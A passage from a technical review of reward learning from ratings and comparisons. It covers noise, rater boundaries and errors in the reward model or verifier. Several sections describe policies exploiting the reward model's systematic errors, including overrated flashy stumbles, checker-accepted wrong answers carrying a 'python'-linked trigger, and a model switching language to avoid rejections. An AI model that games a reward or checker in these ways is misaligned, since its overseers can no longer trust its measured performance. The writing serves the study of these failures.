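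RbRL has nearly the opposite problem. Its loss adds up over clips, so one clip in a hundred has little influence, and common classes can outweigh rare ones. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, where the rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images. Early in training nearly every clip was "bad", so some training batches contained only one class. Such a batch gives RbRL no information about where to put the class boundaries, and the reward model tended to predict the most common class for every clip.

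They made three changes. Every batch now contains clips from all the classes, and the loss gives more weight to rare classes. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If $Q_c$ is the probability that the model gives to the rater's label, this loss is

$$\sum_{i} |\mu_i - Q_i| = 2(1 - Q_c)$$

where $\mu_i$ is 1 for the rater's label and 0 for the others. It can never exceed 2. Its pull on the predicted return equals the pull of cross-entropy multiplied by $2Q_c$, so it fades when the model finds a label implausible. That helps when the label is a mistake. But it also weakens the effect of a correct label that surprises the model, such as the first "good" for an unusual solution.

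On simulated robot-arm tasks, the new loss improved on plain RbRL the most, and the balanced batches and class weights also helped, especially for opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole. Label smoothing, a common remedy that treats each label as slightly uncertain, didn't help. Four classes did worse than two or three on both tasks, which Luu and colleagues attribute to more ambiguous and inconsistent ratings. These comparisons rest on three runs each, but they suggest that RbRL's sensitivity to noise in R4's experiment wasn't specific to that task.

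### Testing different fixed boundaries

Rose and colleagues varied the simulated rater's boundaries, which stood in for a person's criteria. On Cheetah, the running robot, they set a maximum reward of 15, 20, 25 or 30 for a clip and divided the range from zero to that maximum into two or six equal classes. With two classes, the boundary between "bad" and "good" was 7.5, 10, 12.5 or 15. With six, the lowest return for the top class ranged from 12.5 to 25.

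Over five runs per setting, RbRL did best with a maximum of 25 for two classes and 20 for six. With the alternative formula, which measures distance from each class's midpoint, a maximum of 15 was best for both. The position of the boundaries therefore matters even when the rater is perfectly consistent.

Each simulated rater kept the same boundaries for the whole run, and all of them satisfied strict class separation. The experiment compares stricter and more lenient raters one at a time, without mixing them.

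In this experiment, the amount of information per label changes. A boundary that half the clips pass gives one bit per label, while one that only 5% pass gives about 0.29 bits.

This also means a moving standard has an advantage. A rater who keeps "good" at 50 will eventually call almost everything "good", and the labels will no longer separate the agent's better attempts from its worse ones. Raising the standard to 80 lets the rater keep making useful distinctions among the new clips. The harm comes from treating old and new labels as if they meant the same thing.

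### Noise in ratings and comparisons

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests whether noise harms ratings more than other kinds of feedback. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, and descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar states and actions. A program rated 10,000 clips, each up to 50 steps long, on a scale from 1 to 10, with each rating covering an equally wide range of return. They trained the reward model on these ratings by regression.

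To make the ratings noisy, the researchers drew each one from a bell curve centred on the correct rating and cut off at 1 and 10. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns and reversed the label if the noise changed their order, so mistakes mostly affected pairs with similar returns.

On two walking and running tasks, noise lowered the correlation between the learned and true rewards considerably for both ratings and comparisons, but less for descriptions. So the results give little reason to prefer comparisons over ratings for their resistance to noise, at least for this kind of noise.

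Here too the noise preserves the order of the mean ratings. At a noise level of 0.5, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 points before the cut-off, so a single rating is close to random. But a clip that deserves a 1 averages about 4.4, one that deserves a 3 averages 4.9, and one that deserves a 10 averages 6.6. The range has shrunk from 9 points to about 2, but the spacing is still nearly even. A reward model trained on 10,000 labels can recover much of this pattern, and the smaller range mostly doesn't affect policy training.

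A reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy would be. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true ones, but the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. On Humanoid, the correlations were lower, but some agents came close to expert performance. R4 trained the best policy on cheetah-run, although all three comparison methods ordered the trajectories more accurately.

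Moderate noise sometimes improved the policy, particularly when the feedback was corrected behaviour. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise makes the model less reliant on tiny differences between similar clips. They modelled all the noise as independent and symmetric before the cut-off, and they recommend fitting the noise model to measurements of real people.

### How a policy finds overrated behaviour

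A reward model's average error can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform, because training pushes the policy towards behaviour with the highest predicted reward, including behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose a designer chooses among 100 behaviours whose true returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, using a reward model whose errors are independent and have the same spread. The behaviour with the highest predicted return will look about 71 points better than average, but will really be about 35 points better. A perfect reward model would have picked one 50 points better than average. Random errors therefore make the prediction much too optimistic and lose some of the possible gain, but choosing by predicted reward is still far better than choosing at random.

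Systematic errors are different. Suppose 1% of the behaviours an agent tries are flashy stumbles, and the reward model scores them above everything else. These errors hardly affect the model's average accuracy. But if the agent keeps the highest-scoring of 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of keeping a stumble, and with 1,000 attempts it is almost certain to keep one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied random errors in this kind of selection. A 70-billion-parameter reward model compared pairs of chatbot responses in place of people. Smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The largest true gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

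The same formula relating data to results still fitted well after random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. It explained about 95% of the variation, compared with 97–99% without noise. In the paper's theoretical model, a designer should limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, and this limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising past the limit risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

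Evidence on systematic errors comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. These rewards are similar to a rating scale with two classes, and researchers can choose which errors to introduce.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes such a checker by its rates of false positives (wrong answers that it accepts) and false negatives (right answers that it rejects). Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. If a policy answers correctly a share $g$ of the time, its average reward is

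$$0.7g + 0.2(1 - g) = 0.2 + 0.5g$$

This always rises with $g$, so the checker's errors weaken the signal but don't change which policy is best. The slope, 0.5 here, measures how far the checker is from random guessing. But the calculation assumes the same error rates for every kind of answer. If the checker accepts 90% of wrong answers in a particular style, a policy that always gives wrong answers in that style earns 0.9, while an honest policy that is right 60% of the time earns 0.5.

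*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that the harm from a checker's mistake depends on how consistently the checker makes it. When the checker always accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger linked to the word "python", training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the error and learned almost normally. A likely explanation is that wrong answers with the trigger earned an average reward of 0.5, while correct answers still earned 1.

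By analogy, a clumsy but flashy hop is most dangerous when every rater overrates it. If only half of them do, its mean rating may fall below that of a good hop. This is a reason to have several people rate the same kind of behaviour, even if their boundaries differ.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that when a language model's rewards came from its own answers, rewarding wrong answers (false positives) did much more harm than failing to reward right ones (false negatives), even when the total amount of error was the same. Correcting every false negative raised the final accuracy to 74.8%, but correcting only some of the false positives raised it further. Errors that depended on the policy also did more harm than independent errors at the same rate.

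Missed rewards slow learning, and a policy may change its behaviour to avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a model that started to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. A robot could likewise learn to avoid a good gait that raters dislike. The review also finds that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy can't gain reward from them.

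*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell steadily as their share rose, and 20–30% was enough for a measurable loss. This doesn't really conflict with the results for random errors. A wrong reference answer stays wrong every time the model sees the problem, just as a mislabeled clip keeps its one label, so repetition can't average out the error. Noise can also make the best policy harder to reach without changing which policy is best.

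When an agent is still learning, the effect of a rating error depends on whether more labels are coming. If a rising boundary makes early behaviour outrank slightly better new behaviour, the reward model pulls the agent back towards the early behaviour. If the rater is still labelling, new clips of that behaviour will get a lower label, which partly corrects the error. Underrated behaviour is not corrected this way, because the agent stops producing it and the rater never sees it again. If all the ratings were collected before training, neither error is corrected.

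No study seems to have traced the effect of a drifting boundary from people's labels to a trained policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit comparisons of chatbot responses for changes in the rater's state during the work, and raises the possibility that the resulting distortions persist through the reward model and later training.

### When a reversed pair does no harm

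Many wrong orderings make no difference to the final policy. If an agent can reliably produce any of clips A, B, C and D, the reward model only needs to rank D highest, so reversing A and B doesn't change what the agent does. Reversing C and D lowers the agent's return by 15 points, but only if the agent can produce D.

The size of the errors gives a more general condition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average hidden return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the average that the reward model predicts, in the same units. Suppose the prediction is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for any policy. If $\pi^*$ is truly the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the one with the highest prediction, then

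$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \ge \hat J(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \ge J(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

So the chosen policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. If the best policy leads all the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, training on the learned reward still selects it. For example, with errors of up to 7 points, D still ranks above C because it leads by 15, but A and B could swap places if they were only 10 points apart.

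The bound is hard to guarantee because it has to hold for every policy, including those whose behaviour no one has rated. A low error on the labelled clips doesn't ensure this. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and others, which showed that if raising the learned reward must never lower the true one, whatever the policy, the two rewards have to rank all policies the same way, apart from trivial cases.

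Reversing the order of two bad clips can also distort the predicted returns of good clips. The reward model fits a clip's label by assigning rewards to its steps, and good clips may contain some of the same steps. Suppose the rater wrongly puts B below A, and B starts with the same wide stance as D, a good clip. The model may assign the stance a low reward, which lowers D's predicted return as well. A more flexible model could lower the reward for some other feature of B instead, so the harm from the same wrong label can depend on the network.

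Checking the clips that the trained policy produces is therefore more informative than counting reversed pairs in the dataset. If raters see these clips mixed with some of the highest-rated old ones, they judge both by roughly the same standard. If the old clips then get better ratings, the policy has probably been exploiting an error in the learned reward.
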